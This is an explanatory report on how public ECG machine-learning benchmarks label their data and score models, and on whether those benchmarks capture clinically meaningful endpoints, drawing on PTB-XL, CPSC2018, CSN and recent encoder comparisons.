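# Do public medical AI benchmarks measure clinically meaningful endpoints? The case of the electrocardiogram

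## Background: electrocardiograms, benchmarks and endpoints

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. It is cheap, quick and painless, and almost every hospital uses it. Researchers train machine-learning models to read ECGs and compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with a fixed task and a fixed score. For the most widely used benchmarks, experts supplied the correct answers by reading the trace and recording what they saw, such as an irregular rhythm. Doctors and patients also want to know things that nobody can reliably see in the trace, such as whether the heart muscle pumps weakly, whether a valve leaks, or whether the patient will develop heart failure in the coming year. Researchers disagree about whether a model's rank on the standard benchmarks predicts how well it answers such questions.

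### What a 12-lead ECG shows

Each heartbeat starts as an electrical signal in the upper right chamber of the heart. The signal spreads through both upper chambers (the atria), pauses briefly, and runs down into the two large lower chambers (the ventricles), which pump the blood out. Body tissue conducts electricity, so the currents reach the skin, where electrodes pick up small voltage differences. A standard recording lasts 10 seconds and uses ten wires on the limbs and chest, from which the machine calculates 12 leads, each a view of the heart's electrical activity from one direction. Six of the views are in a vertical plane and six in a horizontal one (Cascino and Shea, *Electrocardiography*, MSD Manual). The views overlap a good deal. Any two of the three standard limb leads are enough to calculate the third, and Chen, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled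 electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, treat the leads as projections of a single electrical source.

A normal heartbeat appears on an electrocardiogram as a regular sequence of waves. The small P wave marks the activation of the atria, the tall, narrow QRS complex marks the activation of the ventricles, and the T wave marks the ventricles' electrical recovery. Clinicians learn to read a trace in a set order, which in the online textbook StatPearls (2026) begins with the heart rate and rhythm. In atrial fibrillation, a disorder in which the atria quiver instead of beating, the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals.

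The timing of the waves shows how well the signal travels, which is called conduction. If more than 200 milliseconds pass between the start of the P wave and the start of the QRS complex, the patient has first-degree heart block, which usually needs no treatment. If a QRS complex sometimes fails to appear and that gap does not lengthen beforehand (Mobitz type II block), the patient usually needs a permanent pacemaker soon. A QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds can mean a block in one of the two branches that carry the signal into the ventricles.

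Infarction is the death of heart muscle after its blood supply fails. The ST segment, the stretch of trace between the QRS complex and the T wave, normally lies flat. When it rises in two or more neighbouring leads in a patient with chest pain, an artery has probably closed, and the leads in which it rises point to the part of the heart in danger (leads II, III and aVF for the lower wall). An abnormally wide or deep Q wave, the first downward stroke of the QRS complex, can be a sign of an old infarct. The American *Guideline for the Management of Patients With Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2025) recommends that trained staff record and interpret an ECG within 10 minutes of first contact with the patient. If the ST segment is raised, the patient should go straight to a hospital that can reopen the artery, and doctors there should not wait for blood test results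 before treating. For patients who have the artery reopened by catheter, the guideline cites evidence linking every 30 minutes of delay to a 7.5% higher relative risk of death within a year.

The trace is a much poorer guide to thickened heart muscle (left ventricular hypertrophy). More muscle tends to produce more voltage, so readers add the height of a wave in one chest lead to the depth of a wave in another, and count a sum above 35 millimetres on the paper as a sign of thickening. According to *Models for improved diagnosis of left ventricular hypertrophy*, such rules have high specificity but low sensitivity, meaning they seldom raise a false alarm but miss many thickened hearts. Cascino and Shea note that imaging, especially echocardiography (ultrasound of the heart), has become the main way to diagnose the condition, while the ECG remains critical for rhythm disorders and suspected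 heart attacks.

### How researchers build and compare ECG models

A computer stores an ECG as a table of numbers. Ten seconds of 12 leads, each sampled 250 times a second, give 30,000 numbers. *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models* (2026), a fairly typical recent study, uses inputs of this size. The main part of the model, the encoder, turns the table into a much shorter list of numbers called the embedding. If training has gone well, medically similar ECGs get similar embeddings, and a small, simple model can use the embeddings to make predictions.

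Training a good encoder takes many ECGs, and expert labels are scarce. Most groups therefore pretrain the encoder, which means first training it on a large collection with a task that needs no expert labels. *ECG-SSL* (2026) compares three ways to do this on 1.2 million recordings. In contrastive learning, researchers make two altered copies of each ECG and train the encoder to give the two copies similar embeddings and other ECGs different ones. Feature-consistency learning also trains the encoder to give the two copies similar embeddings, but does not train it to give other ECGs different ones. In masked modelling, researchers hide parts of the signal and train the model to fill them in.

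Encoders can also learn from written reports. The public MIMIC-IV collection holds 800,035 ECGs, each with a text report, from 161,352 patients, and MERL, a widely cited model, was trained to match each ECG to its own report. This training should give an encoder an advantage on any benchmark whose labels resemble the contents of a report. In this field, a foundation model is an encoder pretrained on a very large collection and intended for many tasks.

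Researchers usually test whether pretraining helped in one of two ways. In linear probing, they freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier from its embeddings of labelled ECGs to the labels. *Position* (Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML that is at the centre of the dispute over ECG benchmarks, uses this method and fits a separate classifier for each label. In fine-tuning, researchers continue training the whole encoder on the labelled ECGs, usually in small steps to preserve what it has already learned. *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff, 2025) sets the learning rate 10 to 100 times lower in the encoder than in the new final layer.

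Linear probing takes little compute, and it isolates what pretraining put into the embedding, because the classifier on top is too simple to make up for a poor encoder. But a hospital that wanted the best possible detector would probably fine-tune, so the ranking from linear probes need not be the one that matters in use. Al-Masud and colleagues tested eight foundation models with linear probing, with fine-tuning, and with a frozen encoder and a more flexible final layer. The rankings mostly agreed, but ST-MEM placed much better under linear probing than after fine-tuning, and their own model, ECG-CPC, did consistently worse with the linear layer than with the flexible one. They advise looking at both kinds of test.

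General-purpose chatbots have so far been weak at interpreting ECGs. *CardioBench* (2026) tested large language models on cardiovascular care, and they did worst on ECG interpretation. The best model scored 20.15 on that task, compared with 51.68 for the best model on cardiovascular images.

### How to read the scores

Suppose a model gives five patients a score for some disease, and two of them really have it.

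| Patient | Model's score | Has the disease |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | no |
| B | 0.7 | yes |
| C | 0.6 | yes |
| D | 0.3 | no |
| E | 0.1 | no |

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The table contains six such pairs. B and C, the patients with the disease, each score above D and E but below A, so the model orders four of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

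AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends more than AUROC does on the top of the list. The usual calculation moves down from the highest score and, at each patient who has the disease, takes the share of patients so far who have it. That share is one in two at B and two in three at C, and the average, 0.58, is the AUPRC. If A and D had the disease instead of B and C, the AUROC would still be 0.67, but the AUPRC would rise to 0.75 because the patient with the top score would have the disease. In a large dataset, guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of patients with the disease.

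Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. To act on a score, someone has to pick a cut-off, and then other quantities matter. With a cut-off of 0.65, the model flags A and B.

- Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the disease (two in five, or 40%).
- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags (B but not C, or 50%).
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model leaves alone (D and E but not A, or 67%).
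- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged patients who have the disease (B but not A, or 50%).

Positive predictive value falls steeply when a disease is rare, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. One example from the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed is ValveNet, a model that detects disease of the valves on the left side of the heart. Its AUROCs for three valve defects ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, but with a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 73%, its positive predictive value was only 20%, so four in five alarms were false. Those figures imply that about 8% of the patients had the disease.

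Berger and colleagues want AUPRC reported next to AUROC for every label because, when healthy patients vastly outnumber sick ones, a model can have a good AUROC even if its false alarms far outnumber the true cases it finds. Al-Masud and colleagues, however, rank models by AUROC and cite work that found it more reliable than AUPRC on unbalanced data. AUPRC's chance level also changes with prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.5 can be excellent on one dataset and poor on another. Most ECG papers use macro-AUROC, the unweighted average of AUROC over all labels, as their headline result rather than either metric for a single disease.

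### What medicine means by an endpoint

The standard vocabulary comes largely from trials of treatments. In the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the US National Institutes of Health, an endpoint is a variable with a precise definition that researchers analyse to settle a particular question. The definition normally covers what they measure, when, and with what tool. "Heart failure" on its own is too loose. Berger and colleagues use a version that would pass: an ejection fraction below 40% on an echocardiogram within one year of the ECG. (The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pushes out with each beat.)

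The same glossary defines a clinical outcome as how a person feels, functions or survives, which includes death and being too breathless to climb the stairs. Ejection fraction is a biomarker, a measurable sign of what the body is doing that nobody feels directly. Trials often use a biomarker as a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for a clinical outcome that would take too long to appear. EUPATI's *surrogate endpoint*, a glossary entry for patients, gives the example of blood pressure, which matters because high pressure raises the risk of heart attack and stroke, even if the number itself means little to the patient. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group considers a surrogate validated only when strong clinical data show that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit to patients.

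These terms need adjusting for ECG models. A trial endpoint measures the effect of a treatment, whereas a benchmark endpoint is what the model has to detect or predict. A finding can be worth detecting without being an outcome. Patients cannot feel a raised ST segment, for example, but it can determine which hospital the ambulance drives to. An endpoint can therefore reasonably be considered clinically meaningful if patients feel it or if knowing it would change what a clinician does.

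The second half of that test depends on the situation. A model that estimates ejection fraction from an ECG is useless for a patient who had an echocardiogram this morning, but may be very useful in a clinic with no ultrasound machine, where a low estimate would lead to a referral. Chen and colleagues point out more generally that screening, emergency triage and risk prediction differ in which patients they cover, which errors do the most harm, and what happens after a positive result. Readers can't determine any of these from an AUROC reported without a stated use.

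### Three sources of labels

Every benchmark needs a reference standard, the procedure used to assign the true labels. The most useful way to sort endpoints for ECG models is by the source of those labels.

| Source of the label | Examples | What settles the label |
|---|---|---|
| The trace itself | atrial fibrillation, bundle branch block, raised ST segment | an expert's reading of the same ECG |
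| Another measurement at about the same time | weak pumping, leaking valve, high pressure inside the heart | echocardiogram, catheter or blood test |
| A later event | heart failure within a year, admission to intensive care, death | follow-up tests and hospital records |

Researchers have also classified endpoints in other ways. Berger and colleagues separate structural disease from pressures inside the heart, and distinguish current diagnosis from forecasting in both categories. Al-Masud and colleagues use seven categories, including one for patient characteristics such as age and laboratory values. The source of the label matters most here because it limits what a score can mean. If an expert assigned the label by looking at the trace, the signal contains everything needed to get it right, and a perfect score is possible in principle. A label from an echocardiogram may depend on information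 that the ECG lacks, and a later event also depends on what happens to the patient after the ECG.

The same disease can fall under more than one heading. Thickened heart muscle is a waveform label when an expert applies the voltage rules to an ECG, and a structural label when someone measures the muscle with ultrasound. The voltage rules miss many thickened hearts, so a model that reproduced the expert's readings perfectly would miss them too. Atrial fibrillation can also change category when a model is trained to detect it from ECGs that show a normal rhythm. Attia and colleagues trained such a model in a 2019 study that Chen and colleagues discuss, and it identified patients with the disorder from a single ECG with an AUROC of 0.87.

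Because of results like that one, Berger and colleagues argue that the field tests its encoders on too narrow a set of tasks. Of the 28 papers they surveyed, 25 used at least one of the same three public datasets (PTB-XL, CPSC2018 and CSN), whose labels are mostly about rhythm and waveform. They want benchmarks to add structural disease, pressures inside the heart and forecasts. Reading the trace is itself clinical work, and the 10-minute rule for suspected heart attacks is good evidence of that, though Rao and colleagues were writing about patients and not about benchmarks. This is a reason to keep waveform labels in a benchmark, as Berger and colleagues do, but not a reason to leave out broader endpoints. A stronger objection is that broader endpoints are too noisy to rank models. If the ECG holds only part of the answer, every model will fall well short of a perfect score, and noise may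 hide the differences between models. Berger and colleagues raise a version of this objection themselves. They answer that many influential machine-learning benchmarks drove progress even though scores stayed far from perfect, and that a partial signal can be clinically useful. Their answer addresses the limit on scores, but it takes experiments to find out whether these endpoints can still distinguish between models.

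## Where the labels in the standard datasets come from

In PTB-XL, CPSC2018 and CSN, nearly every label records what a person, or sometimes a machine, read from the ECG trace. The datasets differ in who read the traces, how many people checked each reading, and how well the process is documented.

### PTB-XL

Staff at 51 sites recorded the ECGs in PTB-XL between October 1989 and June 1996, on machines made by Schiller. The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national measurement institute, later acquired the collection and built a database from it. Outsiders had no access until Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) published 21,837 ten-second recordings from 18,885 patients in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*. A later version on PhysioNet, a public archive of medical signals, has the same title but leaves out 38 duplicates (Wagner, Strodthoff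 and colleagues, 2022). It has 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients, though many papers still quote the older figures.

A cardiologist wrote the original report for 67% of the recordings, the ECG machine's software wrote it for 31%, and the other 2% had none. The PTB team made the labels by converting these reports, about 70% of them in German, into statements from a standard vocabulary called SCP-ECG, such as "first degree AV block" or "inferior myocardial infarction". A second cardiologist then reviewed many of the recordings and could change the statements directly.

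This second check was weaker than an independent reading because the second cardiologist corrected existing labels instead of reading the ECG afresh. Nobody recorded which ECGs were checked, so Wagner and colleagues count an ECG as validated by a human only where the database holds direct evidence of it. By that rule, 73.7% of the ECGs were validated. The other 26.3% may have only machine-generated labels, though they believe the true share is lower. They also divided the dataset into ten parts and put only ECGs that were certainly validated into the last two, which researchers use for tuning and for the final test. A human has therefore checked all the test labels, but may not have checked those of about a third of the training ECGs.

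The PTB team converted the hedges in the reports into percentages. A diagnosis got 15% after "cannot rule out", 35% after "likely", 50% after "possible" or "probably", 80% with no qualifier, and 100% after "consistent with". Oddly, "likely" ranks below "possible". The standard benchmark tasks ignore the percentages, so an infarct that the cardiologist could not rule out counts the same as one the cardiologist was sure about.

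### How 71 statements become four tasks

The reports in PTB-XL use 71 statements. Of these, 44 are diagnoses, 19 describe the form of the waves and 12 name a rhythm, with four counted as both diagnosis and form. Wagner and colleagues sorted the diagnoses into 23 subclasses (their text gives 24, but their list has 23) and the subclasses into five superclasses. Researchers usually turn these labels into four tasks, and Berger and colleagues give the size of each.

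| Task | Labels | ECGs | What the labels cover | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPER | 5 | 21,388 | normal ECG, infarction, conduction disturbance, hypertrophy, ST/T change | normal ECG (44%) |
| SUB | 23 | 21,388 | finer versions of the same five, such as inferior infarction or complete left bundle branch block | normal ECG (44%) |
| FORM | 19 | 8,978 | wave shapes, such as Q waves, inverted T waves or premature beats | abnormal QRS complex (37%) |
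| RHYTHM | 12 | 21,030 | heart rhythms, such as atrial fibrillation or a working pacemaker | sinus (normal) rhythm (80%) |

Suppose a report mentions an inferolateral infarct, left anterior fascicular block, and sinus rhythm. In SUB, the ECG is positive for inferior infarction and fascicular block. In SUPER, it is positive for infarction and conduction disturbance, and in RHYTHM, for sinus rhythm. The report has no form statement, so FORM excludes the ECG.

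SUPER and SUB are therefore two groupings of the same reports on the same ECGs, so leading on both does not amount to success on two independent tests. Some of the grouping choices are also debatable. The infarction superclass includes 413 statements of "subendocardial injury", which is damage to the inner layer of the heart muscle and need not be a completed infarct, while statements of ischaemia (poor blood supply) fall under ST/T change. Left ventricular hypertrophy appears as a diagnosis in 2,137 ECGs and again in FORM, as "voltage criteria", in 875.

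### CPSC2018

CPSC2018 comes from the 2018 China Physiological Signal Challenge, a competition. *BenchECG and xECG* (Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues, 2025) lists 6,877 recordings in the dataset, each from a different person and between 6 and 60 seconds long. The dataset has only nine labels: sinus rhythm, atrial fibrillation, first-degree block, left bundle branch block, right bundle branch block, premature atrial beats, premature ventricular beats, lowered ST segment, and raised ST segment.

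CPSC2018 has a different mix of cases from PTB-XL. Right bundle branch block is labeled in 27% of its recordings, compared with 2.5% for the complete form in PTB-XL, and only 13% of its recordings have the sinus rhythm label. Berger and colleagues describe the labels as expert readings of the trace, like those in the other two datasets, but don't say how many readers labeled each ECG or how disagreements were settled.

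Berger and colleagues also drop the few recordings shorter than 10 seconds and cut the rest to 10 seconds, so that every model gets the same input. Cutting a recording can remove the evidence for its label. If a patient's only premature beat came in the fortieth second, the shortened ECG is still labeled "premature beat" but no longer shows one.

### Chapman-Shaoxing-Ningbo (CSN)

CSN has the clearest labelling rule of the three. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A 12-lead electrocardiogram database for arrhythmia research covering more than 10,000 patients*, describe the part from Shaoxing People's Hospital in China, which they published with Chapman University in California. One licensed physician labelled the rhythm and any other conditions, another checked the labels, and a senior physician settled any disagreements.

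Berger and colleagues give the 2020 paper's count of 10,646 patients for the whole of CSN, which has 45,152 recordings. But *A large scale 12-lead electrocardiogram database for arrhythmia study* (Zheng, Guo and Chu, 2022) reports that those patients were only the first part of the database to be shared, and that the full database, which adds recordings from Ningbo First Hospital, covers 45,152 patients. The dataset catalogue ECGBench also lists one recording per patient in *Chapman-Shaoxing (Arrhythmia)*.

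The number of patients matters for how researchers split the data. If 10,646 people had supplied the 45,152 ECGs, they would average more than four each, and a random split would put recordings from the same people in both the training and test sets. A model could then score higher by recognising a person instead of a disease. Berger and colleagues note that they had to split CSN by recording because the files have no patient identifiers. With one recording per patient, splitting this way puts no one in both sets.

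Researchers who use CSN also have to decide which labels to keep. Berger and colleagues kept 48 of the 63 labels they started with. They removed every ECG with a diagnostic code missing from the dataset's own code list, which left 31,898 recordings and no positive cases for 13 labels. Four of those 13 were infarction labels, including the general one for myocardial infarction.

Several fast rhythms start above the ventricles and can look alike on an ECG. According to Zheng and colleagues, cardiologists write the general term "supraventricular tachycardia" when they cannot tell from the ECG alone which of these rhythms a patient has. In CSN, this label therefore reflects what the reader could determine from a ten-second recording.

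To check their labels, Zheng and colleagues trained a conventional classifier to sort the ECGs into four broad rhythm groups. Its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.97, and they take this as evidence that the labels are reliable. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) warns against this kind of inference because a model's performance depends on the model as well as the data. The check is also weak because one of the four groups, sinus bradycardia, is a slow normal rhythm, and the classifier received the heart rate as an input. A high score shows that the physicians applied their labels consistently, but the classifier could learn a consistent mistake just as easily.

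### What "myocardial infarction" means as a label

In PTB-XL, 5,469 ECGs count as positive for myocardial infarction. In hospital, doctors confirm a fresh infarct with a blood test for troponin, a protein that dying heart muscle releases, and often with angiography, an X-ray of the coronary arteries. PTB-XL includes neither result. A positive label means that a cardiologist or a machine read the trace as showing an infarct, with any degree of confidence.

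Most of these infarcts are also not emergencies. Wagner and colleagues extracted the age of the infarct from the reports where they could, but 3,443 of the 5,729 entries are "unknown". Among the rest, 87% are old or becoming old, and only 186 are early and acute. A model that does well on this label is therefore mostly spotting what readers took for the scars of past infarcts, which is only weak evidence that it would catch a heart attack in progress.

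When a label records a reader's interpretation of the ECG, a perfect AUROC means the model's ranking agrees perfectly with the reader's judgement. If the reader missed an infarct that a troponin test would have confirmed, a model that detects it scores lower than an otherwise identical model that repeats the mistake.

The problem is much smaller for rhythm and conduction. Atrial fibrillation is a disorder of the heart's electrical activity, and doctors diagnose it from an ECG, so an expert's reading is about as good a reference standard as exists. Hypertrophy is more like infarction, because the disease is in the muscle and the ECG is indirect evidence. PTB-XL also has 181 ECGs labeled "digitalis-effect" and 97 labeled "electrolytic disturbance or drug", where the reader inferred a cause in the patient's medication or blood from the shape of the waves.

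### How often readers disagree

Nobody has properly measured reader disagreement for these datasets. Becker and colleagues tried to assess label noise in PTB-XL but could not, because most records have only one annotator. Wagner and colleagues report that another cardiologist's review of a random sample of the test set confirmed the labels, but they do not give the sample size or rate of agreement. Neither description of the CSN dataset gives the share of ECGs on which the senior physician had to settle a disagreement.

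Duplicate recordings in PTB-XL give some indication of how consistently its ECGs were labelled. Some recordings had entered the database twice, and the annotators had labelled the copies as if they were separate ECGs. The change log in PhysioNet's *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset 1.0.3* lists 36 such pairs, and in 16 of them the two copies had different labels.

Some of the differences are trivial, such as one extra remark about the T wave, but others are not.

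- In one pair, the first copy had an inferior infarct and the other only non-specific ST changes.
- In another, one copy had ischaemia and the other subendocardial injury. The grouping behind SUPER turns this into ST/T change for one copy and infarction for the other.
- In two pairs, one copy was abnormal and the other normal.
- One ECG had a pacemaker and nothing else on the first copy. On the other it had a pacemaker, two kinds of infarct, a conduction block and premature beats.

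When the labels are grouped into the five superclasses, 10 of the 36 pairs still differ, and four of those differ on whether there was an infarct. The rhythm labels match in all 36 pairs, although the rhythms in the pairs that differ were easy to identify, mostly sinus rhythm.

With 16 disagreements in a sample of only 36, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 30% to 60%, and duplicates may not be typical of the dataset. The log also does not record who or what read each copy, so some of the differences may be between a cardiologist and a machine, or between two readings by the same person. Still, the signals are identical, so a model cannot match both copies when their labels differ. Wagner and colleagues have since given the surviving copies consensus labels, but almost every other ECG in the dataset went through the labelling process only once.

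### The case for reading the trace

Many of these labels matter greatly to patients. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke and severe heart dysfunction. It was the underlying cause of 23,862 US deaths in 2015, according to American Heart Association figures that Zheng and colleagues cite. Doctors who see it on an ECG can start drugs or offer catheter ablation, which destroys the small areas of tissue that sustain the abnormal rhythm. Left bundle branch block in a patient with a weak heart is one of the main reasons to implant a pacemaker that makes the two ventricles contract together. A patient with a raised ST segment may be sent straight to a hospital that can reopen a blocked coronary artery.

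Such findings are clearly clinically meaningful endpoints, because reading the trace is the clinical task, and a model that does it as well as a cardiologist would be valuable wherever there is no cardiologist.

The benchmarks contain few examples of ST elevation. Only 220 of the CPSC2018 recordings that Berger and colleagues use have a raised ST segment. PTB-XL has a form label for ST elevation, but it covers only the non-specific kind and applies to 28 of the original 21,837 ECGs. The second most common label in FORM is "non-diagnostic T abnormalities", a finding that doesn't establish a diagnosis and would rarely change treatment. The argument for waveform labels is therefore strong for perhaps a dozen of them, but it doesn't apply to a score averaged over all the labels in a task, some of which have only one or two positive cases in the test set.

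### Why these three became standard

Hospitals own millions of labeled ECGs, but Berger and colleagues point out that privacy rules and institutional requirements keep most of them private. When PTB-XL came out, most of the open datasets that Wagner and colleagues list had fewer than 100 recordings. An older open collection from the same institute as PTB-XL had 549, with a single label each. The Mayo Clinic's collection had 649,931, but outsiders could not freely use it.

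Ease of use also played a part. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Performance Gaps for ECG Foundation Models*, attribute PTB-XL's popularity to its fixed training and test sets, standard label sets and recommended metrics, which let researchers compare a new model with published scores without rerunning older models. The dataset's PhysioNet page, by Wagner and colleagues, now lists 1,593 publications that cite it. The organisers of the PhysioNet challenges, annual competitions in analysing medical signals, included PTB-XL and CPSC2018 in 2020 and added CSN in 2021. Zheng and colleagues converted CSN's files and diagnostic codes to match the other challenge data, so a group that had written code for one dataset could use the others with little extra work.

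The survey by Berger and colleagues shows how far the habit has spread. They searched six machine-learning and health conferences for papers published from 2019 to 2025 that proposed a reusable encoder for 12-lead ECGs. The search returned 56 papers, of which 11 met their criteria, and they added 17 that those papers cited. Of the resulting 28 papers:

- 23 report results on PTB-XL,
- 15 on CPSC2018,
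- 11 on CSN or one of its two parts, and
- 25 on at least one of the three.

The three exceptions are PCLR, tested on private hospital data; T-S Reverse, tested on data from a 2017 competition; and ECG-FM, tested on MIMIC-IV and a hospital collection. Berger and colleagues started from machine-learning conferences, so their survey probably misses some encoders from medical journals, where clinical endpoints are more common. The survey is good evidence of how machine-learning researchers compare encoders, but weaker evidence about ECG research as a whole.

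A cardiologist's reading comes with the ECG, while a label from an echocardiogram requires a second examination and a way to link the two records. EchoNext, an open dataset of ECGs with echocardiographic labels, appeared only in 2025. The use of waveform labels therefore does not show that anyone chose them as the best test of an encoder.

### Machine-written reports in pretraining

The text reports in MIMIC-IV-ECG, the large collection used to train MERL, also provide waveform information. The ECGs come from routine care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019 (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023). Eight of the 12 papers from 2024 and 2025 in the survey by Berger and colleagues use the collection for pretraining. Like MERL, D-BETA and KED learn from the report text as well as the signal.

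The report text that researchers can download with *MIMIC-IV-ECG* comes from the ECG machine's software. The data dictionary on PhysioNet describes it as a report "generated by the ECG machine". Cardiologists also read most of the ECGs, and a little more than 600,000 of their reports exist, but Gow and colleagues left the wording out of the public release to protect patients' privacy. They provide only identifiers that link an ECG to its cardiologist report.

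The ECG machine's software uses only the trace and basic patient details such as age and sex, so its report cannot include a troponin result or an ejection fraction. An encoder trained to match ECGs to these reports learns the software's reading of rhythm, conduction and wave shape, which is much the same skill that PTB-XL, CPSC2018 and CSN test. This training may improve the encoder's benchmark scores without teaching it anything about the heart beyond the software's own readings.

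Only the text has this limitation. Gow and colleagues also linked the ECGs to the patients' hospital records, which contain diagnoses, laboratory tests and medication. Researchers can use these records to build labels that do not come from reading the trace.

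## How benchmark scores are computed and what they hide

Papers on ECG encoders usually summarize performance across dozens of labels with a single number, the macro-AUROC. Berger and colleagues found that 25 of the 28 papers in their survey (89.29%) used it as the headline result. It is convenient, but it can hide a serious weakness on one disease, and a few ECGs can determine which model ranks first.

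### From ordered pairs to one number

If P of the test ECGs have a label and N do not, there are P × N ways to pair a positive ECG with a negative one, and the formula for AUROC is:

AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (P × N)

For a task with L labels, the macro-AUROC is:

macro-AUROC = (AUROC of label 1 + AUROC of label 2 + … + AUROC of label L) / L

Every label has the same weight in the final score, however many patients have it. In PTB-XL FORM, which has 19 labels, "abnormal QRS complex" has 322 positive ECGs in the test set and "premature complex(es)" has one, but each contributes a nineteenth of the score.

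The average can also hide a weakness that would rule a model out for a particular job, such as detecting thickened heart muscle (hypertrophy). Berger and colleagues used linear probing to compare five pretrained encoders and an untrained one with random weights. On PTB-XL SUPER, the encoder KED had a macro-AUROC of 0.909 and D-BETA had 0.893. D-BETA was better at infarction (0.905 against 0.885) but far worse at hypertrophy (0.813 against 0.896), where it also scored below the untrained encoder (0.847).

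Readers can check for such problems if per-label results are available, but ten of the 28 surveyed papers gave none. Twelve gave no confidence intervals for their main results. Four gave neither per-label results nor confidence intervals, including the papers that introduced MERL and HeartLang, two of the five encoders in the comparison. Seven papers reported AUPRC, but only two, on KED and sEHR-ECG, combined it with per-label results and some measure of uncertainty.

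### How a few ECGs can decide a ranking

When a label has a single positive test ECG, its AUROC is the share of negative ECGs that the model scores below it. The label "premature complex(es)", which PTB-XL abbreviates to PRC(S), has one positive in the FORM test set of roughly 900 ECGs. KED's AUROC on this label was 0.97 and MERL's was 0.76, so KED ranked the positive ECG about 30th and MERL ranked it a little below 200th.

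Divided by 19, that difference moves the gap between the two averages by about 0.011. The averages are 0.851 for KED and 0.853 for MERL, so the effect of one recording is more than five times the 0.002 gap between the models.

Three other FORM labels have fewer than ten positive test ECGs. The table shows how much each of the four labels shifts the comparison.

| Label | Positive test ECGs | KED | MERL | Effect on the average |
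|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature complex(es) | 1 | 0.967 | 0.761 | 0.011 in favour of KED |
| Non-specific ST elevation | 3 | 0.585 | 0.921 | 0.018 in favour of MERL |
| T-wave abnormality | 3 | 0.741 | 0.868 | 0.007 in favour of MERL |
| High QRS voltage | 6 | 0.943 | 0.936 | under 0.001 in favour of KED |

When Berger and colleagues removed all four labels, KED moved into first place with 0.862, against 0.847 for MERL. Removing only the label for the single premature complex would increase MERL's lead to 0.013. MERL had originally ranked first because of the ST elevation and T-wave labels, which had three positive ECGs each.

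The new ranking is fragile too, because nearly all of KED's lead on the remaining 15 labels comes from one label, premature beats that start in the atria. KED scored 0.934 on that label and MERL scored 0.720, with 40 positive test ECGs. Without it, the two models tie at 0.857. The finding that KED detects premature atrial beats better than MERL has reasonable support from those 40 cases, and it is much more useful than KED's first place on FORM.

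The same problem is larger in CSN, where 14 of the 48 labels have fewer than ten positive test ECGs and five have only one. Berger and colleagues published cleaned averages for PTB-XL but not for CSN, though the CSN averages can be calculated from their per-label scores. D-BETA leads KED by 0.947 to 0.910 across all 48 labels, but both models average about 0.955 without the 14 rare labels.

Ventricular bigeminy, a rhythm in which every second beat is premature, accounts for 0.016 of D-BETA's original 0.037 lead over KED. The label has one positive ECG in each of the training, validation and test sets. D-BETA scored 0.992 on it and KED scored 0.244. D-BETA may well be better at unusual beats, since it also leads on the common premature-beat labels in CSN, but one training example and one test example are too few to establish that.

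Rare labels do not distort the results of every benchmark. The smallest label in CPSC2018 has 37 positive test ECGs, and every label in PTB-XL SUPER has more than 250. In PTB-XL RHYTHM, five of the 12 labels have fewer than ten positive cases, but D-BETA scores higher than KED with or without those labels.

Berger and colleagues recommend leaving out labels with too few test cases. This makes the average more stable but can exclude rare, dangerous findings. Second-degree heart block, one form of which usually calls for a pacemaker, has six positive test ECGs in CSN, so the score would not cover it. Their cut-off of ten is also low. Right ventricular hypertrophy passes it with 12 positive cases in PTB-XL SUB, but the 95% confidence interval for MERL's AUROC on it runs from 0.68 to 0.99. Measuring performance on rare findings reliably would require more positive cases.

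### How the bootstrap turns winners into ties

Researchers would like to know whether a model would still be ahead on a different set of patients. They rarely have a second test set, so they simulate one from the first. The paired bootstrap works like this:

1. Draw ECGs at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Some ECGs will appear several times and others not at all.
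2. Score both models on this same new set and subtract one score from the other.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, typically 1,000.
4. Sort the differences and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest form a 95% confidence interval for the difference.

If the interval for the difference includes zero, the models count as tied. The pairing in step 2 matters because a set that happens to contain many easy ECGs raises both models' scores, so their difference varies less than either score does. Two models can therefore differ reliably even when the confidence intervals for their individual scores overlap.

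Al-Masud and colleagues ranked their models this way, giving two models the same rank if the interval for their difference included zero. Berger and colleagues used the bootstrap for their confidence intervals but used a paired permutation test to decide which models were tied. A permutation test estimates how often a gap as large as the observed one would appear if the two models' outputs were interchangeable. Berger and colleagues ran 1,000 permutations and applied the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

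Several models that appeared to lead were then found to be tied with others. With all the training labels, KED scored 0.920 on PTB-XL SUB and MERL scored 0.905, but the difference was not significant. On FORM with 10% of the training labels, D-BETA scored 0.763 and MERL scored 0.735, which was also a tie. The rule for single labels is lenient, because a model counts as tied with the best one if either its AUROC or its AUPRC does not differ significantly.

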